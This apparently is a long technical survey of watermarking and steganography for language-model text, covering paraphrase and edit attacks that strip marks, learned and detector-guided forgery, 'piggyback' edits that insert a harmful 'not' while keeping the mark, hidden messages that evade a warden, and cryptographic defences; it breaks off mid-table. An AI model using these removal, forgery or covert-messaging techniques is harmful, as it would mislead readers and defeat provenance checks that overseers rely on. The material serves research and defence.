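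*VOW* tested whether watermarks survive paraphrasing by two OpenAI models, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and the recent GPT-5.6 Luna. On intact text of about 300 tokens, the three green-list watermarks it tested, including its own, had detection rates above 99%. After either model paraphrased the text, the detector caught VOW's watermark less than 10% of the time at every context length tested, and none of the watermarks in the comparison stayed reliably detectable.

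A paraphrase keeps some of the original's phrases, and in a long enough text these might be enough to reveal the mark. But the phrases most likely to survive are names, technical terms and stock expressions, which carry little of the mark because the chatbot had few plausible alternatives when generating them.

*Look It Up* argues that an attacker who can paraphrase this well could often have an unmarked model write a new essay instead of paraphrasing marked text. If that were always true, paraphrasing would give attackers no new option, and a watermark would catch only people who chose a marked model and left its text alone.

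The argument is weaker when the marked model is much better than the unmarked one, because rewording an essay is easier than writing it. In Tamim and Khan's SynthID-Text experiment, the model that wrote the texts had about six times as many parameters as the paraphraser. A student could take an essay's ideas from the better model and its wording from the weaker one, but would have to check the result, since an automatic measure of similar meaning can easily fail to detect a changed number or a missing "not".

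### Paraphrase informed by the rule

An attacker who knows something about the company's watermarking rule can do the same damage with fewer changes. In 2024 researchers queried five watermarked models many times, compared the answers with ordinary text and built an approximate version of each model's rule, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024). Phan and colleagues note that a rule learned this way can help an attacker remove or forge a mark.

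Unigram's fixed green list doubles its resistance to ordinary editing, but it also makes knowing the list most useful to someone removing the watermark. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token text contains 160 green tokens. A student who replaces words blindly puts a green word back half the time, so it takes more than 100 replacements to bring the expected green count below the threshold. A student who knew the list exactly would need to replace only 32 green words with red ones. In practice, the student's copy of the list would contain mistakes, and many green words have no suitable red substitute.

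Access to the detector also helps someone trying to remove a watermark. Li told Fan Xiaoli (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, that even if OpenAI widened access, it would have to limit users and queries. He expects textGrain mainly to catch people who paste a chatbot's answer without changing it.

### Marks in the meaning of sentences

If rewording destroys a signal in the words, the company could put the signal in the meaning instead. Phan and colleagues describe several watermarks that do this, including SemStamp. These watermarks rely on an encoder, a separate model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. If each sentence were a point on a map, "The soup today was cold" would be very close to "Today's soup was served cold".

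SemStamp divides a map of sentence meanings into regions, and the key determines which regions are allowed. The chatbot writes a sentence, an encoder finds its region, and if that region isn't allowed, the chatbot writes another sentence. The detector finds each sentence's region and counts the sentences in allowed regions. Swapping in a synonym or reordering words usually moves a sentence only a short distance on the map, so it tends to stay in the same region. A related method, k-SemStamp, draws the regions around natural clusters of sentences, and SimMark uses the similarity between one sentence and the next.

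The detector now has only one test per sentence instead of one per token. If half the regions are allowed, all ten sentences of a 200-token passage fall in allowed regions by chance in about one in a thousand unmarked texts. If a paraphrase moves three of those sentences into forbidden regions, the detector can no longer flag the passage with confidence, because seven or more of ten sentences fall in allowed regions by chance in 17% of unmarked texts. Allowing only a quarter of the regions makes each test stronger, but the chatbot must write about four versions of every sentence.

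Phan and colleagues say meaning-based marks tolerate word-level edits better, but list several drawbacks. The extra drafts slow the chatbot down, and the company has to keep the same encoder for as long as it wants to detect old texts. An encoder may also place a sentence and its translation in different regions if it handles one of the languages badly. Sander and colleagues agree that meaning-based marks are more robust, but left them out of their comparison because the encoder makes them harder to deploy. Neither *VOW* nor Tamim and Khan tested them, so the evidence that paraphrase by a strong model defeats watermarks comes almost entirely from tests of marks in word choice.

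A meaning-based mark would still be harder to detect if a student changed the meaning, for instance by replacing examples or dropping a paragraph. Li regards marks in meaning and structure, along with detectors that combine several signals, as the two main directions for future work, and says that both face considerable technical problems.

The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) finds that when a mark survives heavy editing, a forger can alter the text, keep the mark and attribute the result to the company that marked the original. It also finds that marks nobody can forge are easy to remove.

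## What can be proved about surviving edits

Experiments with synonym substitution and paraphrasing show whether a hidden signal survives those attacks. A proof of robustness covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has tried, but an attacker can exceed that limit.

### A closeness rule and an attacker

To state robustness exactly, a designer chooses a closeness rule and lists what the attacker can use. Let $\Phi(t,y)=1$ mean that the rule counts the text $t$ as close to the answer $y$. In the definition that Lin and colleagues use, a watermark is robust if every efficient attacker who produces a text $t$ satisfies

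$$\Pr[\,\Phi(t,y)=1 \text{ for some answer } y \text{ the attacker received, but the detector does not flag } t\,]\le\text{negligible}$$

A probability is negligible if it falls faster than 1 divided by any power of the key's length. The attacker may query the marked model as often as time allows. If the company keeps its detector private, the attacker may also submit texts and see which ones the detector flags.

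In steganography, Bob has to recover a message, not just a yes-or-no answer. Qi and colleagues let the warden substitute at most a share $\alpha$ of the words, insert at most $\beta$ and delete at most $\gamma$. With limits of 10%, 5% and 5%, the warden can make up to 20 substitutions, 10 insertions and 10 deletions in a 200-word letter, and Bob must still recover the message almost every time.

The choice of closeness rule determines what such a guarantee is worth. Suppose a chatbot wrote "The soup today was cold" and somebody changed it:

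| Altered text | Positions that differ | Edits needed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup today was hot | 1 of 5 | 1 | Opposite |
| Sadly the soup today was cold | All | 1 | Same |
| Today they served cold soup | All | 5 | Same |

A rule that compares the texts position by position covers only the change to "hot". Edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, also covers the added "Sadly". Neither covers the paraphrase, which is what a student gets from a rewriting tool. A rule about meaning would cover it, but proofs need an exact measure and nobody has one for meaning, so the existing proofs count changed words or bits. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single rule could match every judgement about who copied what.

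Designers used to define robustness differently for each scheme, which made the proofs hard to compare. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach propose a common form, in which the detector must flag any text that approximates enough blocks of the model's output. Each designer then defines "approximates", "enough" and "blocks". They also noticed that earlier proofs covered only one answer to one question, although even honest users ask follow-up questions. They proved that the undetectable watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir stays robust when a user asks many questions, each depending on the earlier answers, although that watermark's blocks have to survive word for word.

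### A code that looks random

A scheme that computes each keyed number from the text just before it faces a trade-off that is hard to avoid. A longer context makes the mark easier to destroy by editing, but a short context recurs across answers, so an observer can notice the repeated choices.

In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn avoid this conflict with an error-correcting code whose pattern only somebody with the key can see. Ordinary codes have an obvious pattern. For example, to send 010 over a noisy line, a sender can repeat each bit three times, giving 000111000, and the receiver takes a majority vote on each group of three. Anyone can see the repetition, so a company that steered its model with such a code would leave a visible trace.

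The key is a long list of small sets of positions, such as positions 5, 90 and 212. In every codeword, the bits at each set's positions add up to an even number, apart from noise that the program adds on purpose. Each such rule is called a parity check. A random string passes each check half the time, so the detector flags a text that passes well over half of them.

To make a codeword, the program starts from a large table of bits in which every column passes all the secret checks. It adds up a random selection of columns, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, which gives a sum that also passes the checks, and then flips some of the sum's bits. Christ and Gunn show that the table itself looks random. To show that the codewords do too, they assume learning parity with noise (LPN), which says that nobody can efficiently tell noisy sums of a random table's columns from coin tosses, even with the table in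 hand. One version of their proof needs LPN to hold against attackers running for about $2^{\sqrt n}$ time, for codewords of $n$ bits. The other needs only the ordinary hardness of LPN but adds a less established assumption.

The company draws a new codeword for every answer and uses it to steer the model's draws, as described earlier. The model's preferences make some written bits differ from the codeword, and a student's edits change more of them. The detector treats both as transmission errors. If the preferences make a share $q_1$ of the bits wrong and the edits flip a share $q_2$ at random, a check on $t$ positions succeeds with probability

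$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[(1-2q_1)(1-2q_2)\big]^t$$

leaving aside the deliberate noise. Suppose the preferences spoil 30% of the bits and the edits flip 10%. A check on three positions then succeeds 51.6% of the time, and the detector needs about 15,000 checks to reach the threshold of 4 used earlier. Since the construction has slightly fewer checks than bits, the codeword would also need more than 15,000 bits.

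Short checks are easy to find, however. A codeword of 15,000 bits has about 560 billion sets of three positions, and a determined attacker could test them all. With checks on 14 positions there would be about $3\times10^{47}$ sets, far too many to search, but the detector would then need around $10^{15}$ checks. In the proof, $t$, the number of positions in each check, grows with the logarithm of the codeword's length. This makes the search slow and the signal readable once the codeword is long enough, but that may require a text much longer than an essay.

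Christ and Gunn proved that their code can correct any fixed share of wrong bits below one half, the point at which the text would have no connection to the codeword. The watermark they build from it provably survives random substitutions at any such rate if the text has enough entropy.

### Insertions, deletions and better-informed attackers

A deleted word shifts everything after it, so the detector compares the later bits with the wrong positions in the codeword. Christ and Gunn replace each bit of the codeword with a random block in which that bit is in the majority. A block of 101 random bits typically has about ten more of one value than of the other. If a user deletes words at random, the blocks shrink at roughly the same rate, so the detector can cut the remaining text into equal pieces and take a majority vote in each. The code corrects the votes that come out wrong. Theirs was the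 first undetectable watermark proved to survive when a user asks for emojis at random places between the words and then deletes them. The proof also requires that the text doesn't repeat itself too much.

An attacker who chooses where to delete is harder to resist. Golowich and Moitra (2024) handled this case with codewords in which each symbol identifies a position in a hidden binary codeword, so deleting or inserting one symbol does not change the positions the others identify. The code tolerates edits to nearly all symbols, but it needs a very large alphabet, so each word must have a lot of entropy.

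Attackers also differ in what they know. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), Alrabiah and colleagues consider an attacker who can request many codewords and submit altered ones to the decoder, choosing each request after seeing the earlier results. A student who can query both the chatbot and its detector is in this position. They showed that a simple change makes Christ and Gunn's code safe against such an attacker.

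The strongest attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, built a code that tolerates a fixed share of insertions, deletions and substitutions even from this attacker. A company could then publish its detection key without making the mark easier to remove. (Stopping people who hold that key from forging the mark is a separate problem.)

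They start from an ordinary error-correcting code called Reed–Solomon. The company secretly shuffles the positions of each codeword, secretly relabels the symbols at each position and replaces some symbols at random. A key holder undoes the shuffling and relabelling and decodes as usual. The claim that the result looks random is a new conjecture, which they call the permuted codes conjecture. In general, all three kinds of scrambling are necessary:

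- Without the random errors, earlier researchers had already found an attack.
- Without the relabelling, several Reed–Solomon codewords together satisfy a simple equation that random strings would not.
- Without the shuffling, an outsider can add pairs of binary codewords to cancel the relabelling and then run the ordinary decoder.

There is some evidence for the conjecture. It follows from an older conjecture that cryptographers used for private database searches. Also, a small number of codewords over a small alphabet are provably almost indistinguishable from random strings. If somebody disproved the conjecture, the code would still correct errors, but outsiders might be able to detect the mark.

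Christ, Golowich and colleagues also explain why they accepted the risk of a new conjecture. All earlier codes hide structures of about $\log n$ positions, so an attacker can search for them in roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, which is slow but much faster than cryptographers like. Other researchers showed in 2025 that standard tools such as public-key encryption are not enough to build a pseudorandom code, at least when used as black boxes. A construction needs a more specific assumption, such as LPN or permuted codes.

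### How much choice the text must offer

All these guarantees depend on the text's entropy, and the early ones require a lot of it. Christ and Gunn's method works on bits, and encoding a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits. If a proof requires a tenth of a bit of entropy per bit of encoded text, the model's output must have 1.7 bits of entropy per token, which is more than Pang and Bai measured for either of the models they tested.

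In *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass keep the binary code but steer the choice of whole tokens. Their watermark needs only a fixed share of the tokens in a long enough passage to have one bit of entropy each, however large the vocabulary. It tolerates the substitution of just under half the tokens, at random positions, by an attacker who decides in advance what may replace each token, such as a synonym or a blank. This kind of attack is closer to real editing than flipping the bits of a token's number.

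They also show why nobody can do much better when every token offers exactly one bit. Suppose a model writes 200 words, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing at most 100 words, an attacker can turn the answer into any of slightly more than half of all possible sequences. Unless some of these escape the detector, it flags more than half of all random sequences and will often accuse innocent writers.

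When the attacker chooses the edits, the guaranteed tolerance is much smaller. For a watermark based on permuted codes, the tolerance scales roughly with the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides the tolerance by about 128. In Mazor and colleagues' version, it scales with the fourth power of the share of tokens that have a bit of entropy.

| Construction | Changes that the watermark survives | Who chooses the changes | Entropy needed |
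|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden parity checks | Any fixed share of substituted bits below half; with varied text, also random deletions | Chance | Grows with the vocabulary |
| Symbols that name positions | Edits to nearly all tokens | An attacker without the key | Grows with the security level |
| Permuted codes | A small fixed share of any edits | An attacker with the key | Grows with the vocabulary |
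| Parity checks, steering whole tokens | Just under half the tokens substituted | Chance | One bit in a fixed share of tokens |
| Permuted codes, steering whole tokens | A small fixed share of any edits | An attacker | One bit in a fixed share of tokens, across the whole text |

The detection guarantee in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Abdalla and Vershynin, 2025) depends on the probability that the model does not pick its most likely token. If that probability averages 30%, the theorem guarantees detection at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 only after about 61,000 tokens, even if nobody has edited the text. Practical detectors need a few hundred tokens, so the length required by a proof can be far greater than the length needed in practice.

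### The same code as robust steganography

Alice can use a pseudorandom code to send a message that survives editing. In the hash-based scheme, a sentence that the warden rewords may give Bob a wrong bit, and he can't correct it. Alice could add an ordinary error-correcting code after the encryption, but then the warden could find its pattern by computing the public hashes of her sentences. If she repeated each bit three times, for example, the warden would see the repeats.

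Earlier researchers hid the pattern left by error correction by having Alice and Bob share a counter, so that each letter used fresh random bits. But if one letter goes missing, they may no longer agree on the count. A pseudorandom code replaces both the encryption and the error correction, because its codewords already look random. Christ and Gunn proved that the resulting scheme is as secret and as robust as the code, and it needs no counter. They describe it as the first such scheme with any proven robustness.

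To send a long message efficiently, Alice first uses the code to send a short random seed. She and Bob both stretch the seed into a long pad of random-looking bits. Alice then applies any ordinary error-correcting code to the message, XORs the result with the pad and sends it.

Half the reworded sentences still give the right bit, so if the warden rewords 80% of the sentences in a long enough letter, only about 40% of the bits are wrong and the message survives. If he rewords every sentence, half the bits are wrong and no code can recover the message. Merging or splitting sentences shifts the later bits, so Alice then needs a code that handles insertions and deletions.

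### Why no watermark survives every rewrite

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark weak if it resists only a specified set of changes, and strong if it resists every efficient attacker who preserves the text's quality. All the constructions above are weak in this sense. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions, even if the detector is private and the attacker doesn't know which method the company uses.

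The attacker has to be able to judge quality. Let $Q(x,y)$ be a grade between 0 and 1 for the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The attacker wants an answer without the watermark that gets at least as high a grade as the watermarked one, though it need not have the same meaning. For example, a student with a watermarked essay on the French Revolution can hand in a different essay on the topic if it would earn at least as high a grade.

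The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving the grade. For example, a weak model could delete six words and fill the gap. If the grade drops, the attacker undoes the change and tries again. If half the changes preserve the grade, the attack takes twice as many attempts.

Finally, the attacker must be able to get from any good answer to any other through a chain of acceptable changes, and after enough steps the current text must no longer depend on the starting text. Similarly, after enough shuffles of a deck of cards, nobody can infer the original order.

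The conclusion follows from the detector's own soundness. The attacker's changes don't depend on the key, so after enough of them the text doesn't depend on it either. A sound detector almost never flags such a text, because otherwise it would also flag innocent people's writing. If the false-positive rate is $\epsilon$, the basic version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about

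$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{2}$$

The factor of one half appears because this version assumes mixing only among answers of at least median quality, so it covers only the better half of the model's answers. If mixing also holds among weaker answers, the success rate approaches $1-\epsilon$.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news passages by Llama 2, using a small model to replace short stretches and another to judge the results. Average $z$ fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list method, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a distortion-free mark. GPT-4 scored the successfully attacked texts against the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average was between −0.07 and −0.09, which indicates little loss of quality. When the small model wrote the passages alone, GPT-4 rated Llama's version better all 40 times, so most of the quality of the attacked texts came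 from the marked text.

### Testing the premises

The main experimental reply is *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025). It tests seven kinds of edit, from single words to whole documents, against the green-list method and two watermarks that take account of meaning.

They found that automatic judges were unreliable. People compared 795 edited texts with the originals, and the best automatic judge reached an F1 score, which counts both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected edits, of only 77%. Over hundreds of steps such mistakes add up. Judging is probably harder still for specialised text, since a judge that can't tell whether a legal argument is sound will accept edits that ruin it. But these judges date from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues expected better models to help the attacker more than the defender. Length was less of a problem for the attacker in their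 tests. The green-list signal grew with length in unedited text, but after the attack it stayed low even beyond 400 tokens.

Mixing is the most doubtful premise. Harel-Canada and colleagues took two answers to the same prompt, edited one up to 1,000 times and asked a model which answer the result came from. The model, with help from stronger ones in the difficult cases, was right in all 4,555 tests. The researchers also doubt that every good answer can be reached from every other. If *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good stories, the ones halfway between them may be muddled, in which case an attacker who rejects every bad draft could never get from one story to the other.

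This weakens the theorem but doesn't show that the mark survives. An essay can lose every word choice that the detector relied on and still keep its argument, which can reveal its origin. The removal rate is a better test. The attack removed the mark in 26% of cases on average, or about 10% after human reviewers rejected the texts that had become worse. An attacker who could watch the detector's score and stop at the best moment would have succeeded in 36% of cases, before any check on quality.

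The averages include some poor methods that a sensible attacker would avoid. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the meaning-aware marks in 75% of cases, and in about 49% after the human review. Ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination, so these figures are rough. The attack can also be slow, as one document paraphraser took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps. However, the theorem's attacker is deliberately generic, and a single paraphrase by a good model has defeated several marks in other experiments.

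The theorem also allows the edited text to go off topic as long as its grade stays the same, which is no use to someone who wants an unmarked copy of a particular contract. If we require the edited text to keep the original meaning, the argument still works against marks in word choice, provided the attacker can mix over all the ways of expressing that meaning. It does not work against a mark in the meaning itself, because the attacker has to preserve that meaning.

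### An active warden

The same argument applies to steganography if the warden may replace Alice's letter with any equally good letter. After enough changes, the letter no longer depends on her key or her message, so Bob can only guess the message, but Alice's secrecy is unaffected. No pseudorandom code lets Bob recover the message, because these codes tolerate only a fixed share of edits and the warden has exceeded it.

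A censor who has to preserve the meaning can still paraphrase away a message hidden in the wording, but not one hidden in the meaning, such as an agreement that a complaint about the soup means "tonight" and a complaint about the bread means "tomorrow". That code carries only one bit, though, and Alice has to send a complaint to use it. The censor also doesn't know which letters hide messages, so he would have to rewrite every letter, which would take a hundred or more steps each with the theorem's attack.

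## Forged watermarks

A forger makes a company's detector flag text that the company's model did not write, perhaps to convince people that its chatbot wrote a racist joke or gave dangerous medical advice. An ordinary false positive has the same result, but it happens by chance, to text written independently of the key.

Soundness keeps false positives rare only for text that doesn't depend on the key. A forger can create text that does depend on it, even without knowing the key. Watermarked answers contain the key's favoured words unusually often, so anyone who studies enough of them learns something about the key. A forger can also use a public detector. Suppose the forger has an unmarked model write the same false medical advice in many different wordings and submits each one. If the detector's false-positive rate is 3 in 100,000, it flags one after about 33,000 attempts on average. Each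 version had only that small chance of being flagged, so the detector is still sound, but the forger publishes only the flagged one.

Honest people can also lose the protection of soundness. Lin and colleagues give the example of somebody who reads a watermarked answer and rewrites it thoroughly to avoid copying, but the new text still correlates with the key.

### Learning the rule from marked answers

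*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) describes an automated way to learn green lists. The attacker asks the marked model ordinary questions and counts how often each word follows each short context. A different, unmarked model answers the same questions for comparison. If "grey" follows "cold and" 88% of the time in marked text and 50% of the time in ordinary text, the ratio is 1.76, which suggests that "grey" is on the green list after those words. The method caps the ratio at 2 and divides it by 2, so "grey" scores 0.88. "Overcast", which is rarer in marked text than in ordinary text, scores 0. The attacker then runs an open model and raises the probability of high-scoring words.

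The researchers collected 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at OpenAI's January 2024 prices, though about 10,000 worked nearly as well. When they forged a green-list mark that earlier work had considered safe, over 80% of the texts both triggered a watermark detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and got an acceptable grade from GPT-4. The attacker's model refused only 4% of harmful requests, while one of the marked models refused all of them, so a forger could put the mark on text that the marked model would not write.

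A newer attack, *DITTO* (2025), trains a model on watermarked answers until it reproduces the watermark. It worked against SynthID-Text's method as well as green lists. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one learned forgery fooled the detector 98% to 100% of the time, but only 47% to 64% of the time when the text also had to pass an automatic quality check. That attack needs the marked model's scores for candidate tokens, which a company can withhold.

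A company can also make the rule harder to learn by using more preceding words. With 100,000 possible tokens there are $10^{15}$ possible three-token contexts, and a forger sees most of them rarely or never. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tried Jovanović and colleagues' method on Meta's TextSeal. The method forged most texts when the rule used two preceding tokens and at most 3% when it used three. But the extra token also makes the mark easier to remove.

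Another defence is to switch between several keys, so that the forger's counts mix several rules. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, found that learned forgery succeeded 91% of the time against one key, 13% against three and almost never against more than seven. (Their forger had 2.2 million tokens to learn from. Jovanović and colleagues, who normally collected up to ten times as much, report success against several keys too.)

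But using several keys also makes the watermark easier to remove. After "The soup today was", one key may favour "cold" and another "hot". An attacker who requests the next word many times gets words chosen with all the different keys. Their frequencies approximate the model's ordinary probabilities, so the attacker can use them to pick an unmarked word. Repeating this for each word removed the watermark 36% of the time with three keys and over 97% with more than seven.

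According to Milis and colleagues, Aremu and colleagues use key switching to detect forgery. A genuine answer matches only one of the company's keys, but a forger who learned from text watermarked with different keys tends to produce text that matches several.

### Traces of a learned forgery

Even with a single key, a forger knows the colours only of word sequences that appeared in the collected answers. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) uses this limitation to detect forgeries. Forged text has more green tokens in common phrases, which the forger has seen often, than in rare ones. The company's own program has access to every colour, so genuine text should not show this pattern.

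Common phrases often allow only one sensible next word, and its colour is random even in genuine text. To correct for this, the company gives its model the first 25 tokens of the disputed text, has it write a new continuation, and checks whether colour and commonness are related in the same way in both texts.

The researchers set the test to wrongly flag 1% of genuine watermarked texts as forged. At 500 tokens, it caught between 16% and 62% of forgeries, depending on the attack and the watermark. At 3,000 tokens, it caught more than 90% in every case. Because the company can join several texts from one source, the test works better against many forged reviews than against a single forged letter. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that a forger who chose more carefully what to learn might avoid leaving these traces.

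### One added word

A forger doesn't have to learn anything about the key if a small change to a genuine watermarked answer is enough. Suppose a chatbot's 200-token answer about some tablets has 160 green tokens and includes the sentence "You should stop taking them if a rash appears." The forger changes it to "You should not stop taking them if a rash appears."

If each token's colour depends on the token before it, the change affects only two tests, the one for "not" and the one for "stop", which now follows a different word. Even if both come out red, 159 of the 201 tokens are green:

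$$z=\frac{159-100.5}{7.09}=8.25$$

The original answer had a $z$ of 8.49. With a rule that uses four preceding words, the change affects five tests and $z$ is still at least 7.8, far above the threshold of 4. The model wrote almost all of the text, as the detector indicates, but not the dangerous instruction.

Pang and colleagues use the term "piggyback attack" for editing watermarked text so that its meaning changes but the watermark is still detected. In one example, a watermarked paragraph about Alan Turing keeps its $z$-score of 5.98 after edits that make him an American born in 1950 who worked on "mathematical biology and musicology". They also had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each of many watermarked passages to make them false or reverse their meaning. About 94% were still detected as watermarked. The researchers read a sample of 100 and found that 92 were fluent and either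 inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original.

The tests for learned forgery don't help here, because nearly all of the text is genuine. Gloaguen and colleagues checked that their test does not mistake watermarked text for a forgery after people have edited it. The colour of the added "not" doesn't reveal the edit either, because an added word is green half the time by chance.

Robustness makes this attack easier, because a watermark designed to survive a student's edits will also survive a forger's edits. Suppose the forger spreads extra words evenly through the 200-token answer without knowing their colours. On average, $z$ stays above 4 for up to 25 added words if the rule uses the four preceding words, and for up to about 87 if it uses one. With Unigram's fixed green list, the forger can add 700 words, which is most of the resulting text.

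Lin and colleagues' definition of forgery doesn't cover such small changes. Their remedy uses a modified digital signature and has the detector also return the original passage, so a reader can see that "not" wasn't there.

Another approach is to make the mark sensitive to meaning. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (An and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains its model of meaning to react to changes that distort the sense and ignore those that preserve it. Without such training, a semantic mark can be especially bad at revealing tampering. In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a drop in a mark's score would expose altered text. One older semantic mark exposed none of it in half of the settings.

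Feng and colleagues avoid the conflict between surviving edits and detecting them by putting two signals into every token. The robust signal depends only on the preceding token, and the fragile one depends on all the text so far. Adding "not" halfway through an answer disrupts the robust signal in two tokens and the fragile signal in the whole second half. If the robust score is high and the fragile score is low, the detector reports that the text came from the model and that somebody has altered it.

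At a 1% false-alarm rate, this method caught between 89.5% and 100% of altered texts, while no single-signal mark caught more than 23.1%. The attackers in these tests replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens, or reversed a text's sentiment while changing a limited number of words. A single "not" added near the end would be harder to catch, because few tests come after it. The fragile signal also can't distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a reversed warning.

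The two signals have to share the model's entropy. In one setting, giving the robust signal four fifths of the entropy instead of half raised detection after paraphrase from 82.0% to 92.4%, but lowered the fragile signal's detection of reversed texts from 99.4% to 97.2%.

### Using the detector as a guide

If a public detector reports a score, a forger can use it to choose words. The forger generates several likely next words with their own model, submits the text with each one to the detector, and keeps a word that raises the score. Pang and colleagues needed about three queries per token, or around 600 for a 200-token text. They succeeded 98% of the time against two green-list watermarks and 85% of the time against a distortion-free one.

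Pang and colleagues stopped this attack by adding noise to the score. The noise comes from a keyed function of the submitted text, so a forger who resubmits the same text gets the same noise and can't average it away. In their test, the forger's success fell to zero, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. A forger could still learn the colours by changing many words at once, but this takes many more queries, so the researchers also recommend limiting queries and checking users' identities.

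Milis and colleagues measured how much different kinds of detector help an attacker forge a watermark. The attackers tried to add the watermark to human-written answers by rewording the whole answer or replacing 10% of its words. They succeeded at most 0.4% of the time without a detector, at most 1.1% with one that answered only yes or no, and up to 78.6% with one that showed a score for every token. A detector that gives one overall probability is nearly as dangerous, because the attacker can submit a text with and without a word and work out that word's score.

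A yes-or-no detector helps someone removing a watermark more than someone forging one. Against a Gumbel watermark with one key, access to such a detector raised the success rate of rewording from 70.4% to 81.4%. But many removal attacks succeed without any detector, so a public detector mainly adds a risk of forgery, and mostly when it shows scores.

### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose a watermark that chooses between two keys by coin flip at every token, as in the first version of TextSeal. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other private, so a forger with the public detector can raise only the score for the public key.

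The company checks a disputed text in two steps. It first combines the scores from both keys to decide whether the text is marked. It then compares the two scores, which should be about equal in genuine text because each key governed about half the tokens. To judge whether a gap is too large to be chance, the program randomly swaps the two keys' scores at each token, repeats this 50,000 times, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 genuine texts should fail this test.

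In one experiment, forgers who saw every token's public score replaced up to 20% of the words in answers written by people. The public detector flagged 99.3% of the results. The company's combined test flagged 84.9%, but the comparison identified most of these as forgeries, so 18.8% of the forgeries passed both checks. When a forger kept the gap small by stopping soon after passing the public threshold, 44.7% passed both checks.

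These figures are for a detector that shows every token's score, but Milis and colleagues recommend releasing one that gives only a yes or a no. They don't claim that the scheme is unforgeable. Someone who has only the public detector can't recognize a forgery that passes it, so the victim still has to ask the company to check the private half. The comparison also misses an added "not", because that weakens both signals about equally.

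### Planted messages

Alice and Bob have to worry about forgery too. A warden who suspects them may plant a message, perhaps telling Bob to bring everyone involved in the escape to the east gate at midnight. In Simmons's original story, the warden allows the letters partly because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners this way. The prisoners agree to write only if they can check where a message came from.

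Encryption alone doesn't stop the warden from tampering with a message. In the hash-based scheme, each sentence gives one encrypted bit, and anybody can compute the hash. If Alice encrypts by adding a random-looking pad to the message bit by bit, each encrypted bit affects only the matching bit of the message. The warden can reword a sentence until its hash changes, which flips that bit when Bob decrypts. If the warden guesses which bit separates "tonight" from "tomorrow", he can change one to the other without reading the message. He can also deliver a copy of an old letter.

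An authentication tag prevents both tricks. Alice and Bob share a second secret key. Alice feeds this key, the letter's number and the whole message into a pseudorandom function, and hides the first 32 bits of the result along with the message. Bob repeats the calculation on the message he recovers and ignores the message if the tags differ. Without the key, the warden has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of guessing the right tag for a new message, and an old letter fails because its number is wrong. With a model that averages 0.8 bits of entropy per token, the tag takes up about 40 tokens. A fixed password would be simpler but wouldn't work, because the warden could change the rest of the message and leave the password alone.

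Alice and Bob don't face the company's conflict between robustness and forgery, because Bob relies on the hidden message, not the visible text. If Alice protects the message and its tag with an error-correcting code, Bob can recover both exactly after the warden has reworded some sentences, even if the warden changes "the soup was cold" to "the soup was not cold". A chatbot's reader relies on the visible words, so a forger can mislead the reader by changing them while the watermark survives.

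## Why a watermark is not a digital signature

Alice's authentication tag convinces Bob that a letter came from her, but it wouldn't convince anyone else, because Bob has the same key and could have computed the tag himself. If Alice denied writing the letter, a prison governor couldn't tell which of them was lying. A digital signature avoids this problem because Alice signs with a private key that only she has, and anyone can check the signature with her public key.

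### What a signature guarantees

Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme as a game, which Fairoze and colleagues use as the basis of their watermark. A forger gets the public key and may request signatures on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results. The forger then has to produce a message $m^*$ that is not among them, together with a signature $\sigma^*$ that passes the check. The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient forger satisfies

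$$\Pr[\,\text{the check accepts } (m^*,\sigma^*) \text{ and nobody signed } m^*\,]\le\text{negligible}$$

At the usual security level of 128 bits, an attack should take about $3\times10^{38}$ steps. Letting the forger choose the messages is realistic for a chatbot, because its users can do almost the same. If a company signs everything its chatbot writes, a user can ask for nearly any sentence and get it back with a signature.

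The signing program usually signs a hash of the message, a short summary that changes completely if a single bit of the message changes. Adding a comma to "The soup today was cold" therefore makes the signature check fail, as does changing "cold" to "hot". The check doesn't show how much has changed or whether the change matters.

A signature doesn't need any entropy in the text, because it is a separate value sent with the message. A company can sign "2 + 2 = 4" or a list of prime numbers, although neither has enough entropy to hold a watermark.

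### The two compared

The table compares a signature with a secret-key watermark of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

| | Digital signature | Secret-key watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a positive result | The holder of the private key signed exactly this text | The marked model probably chose many of these words |
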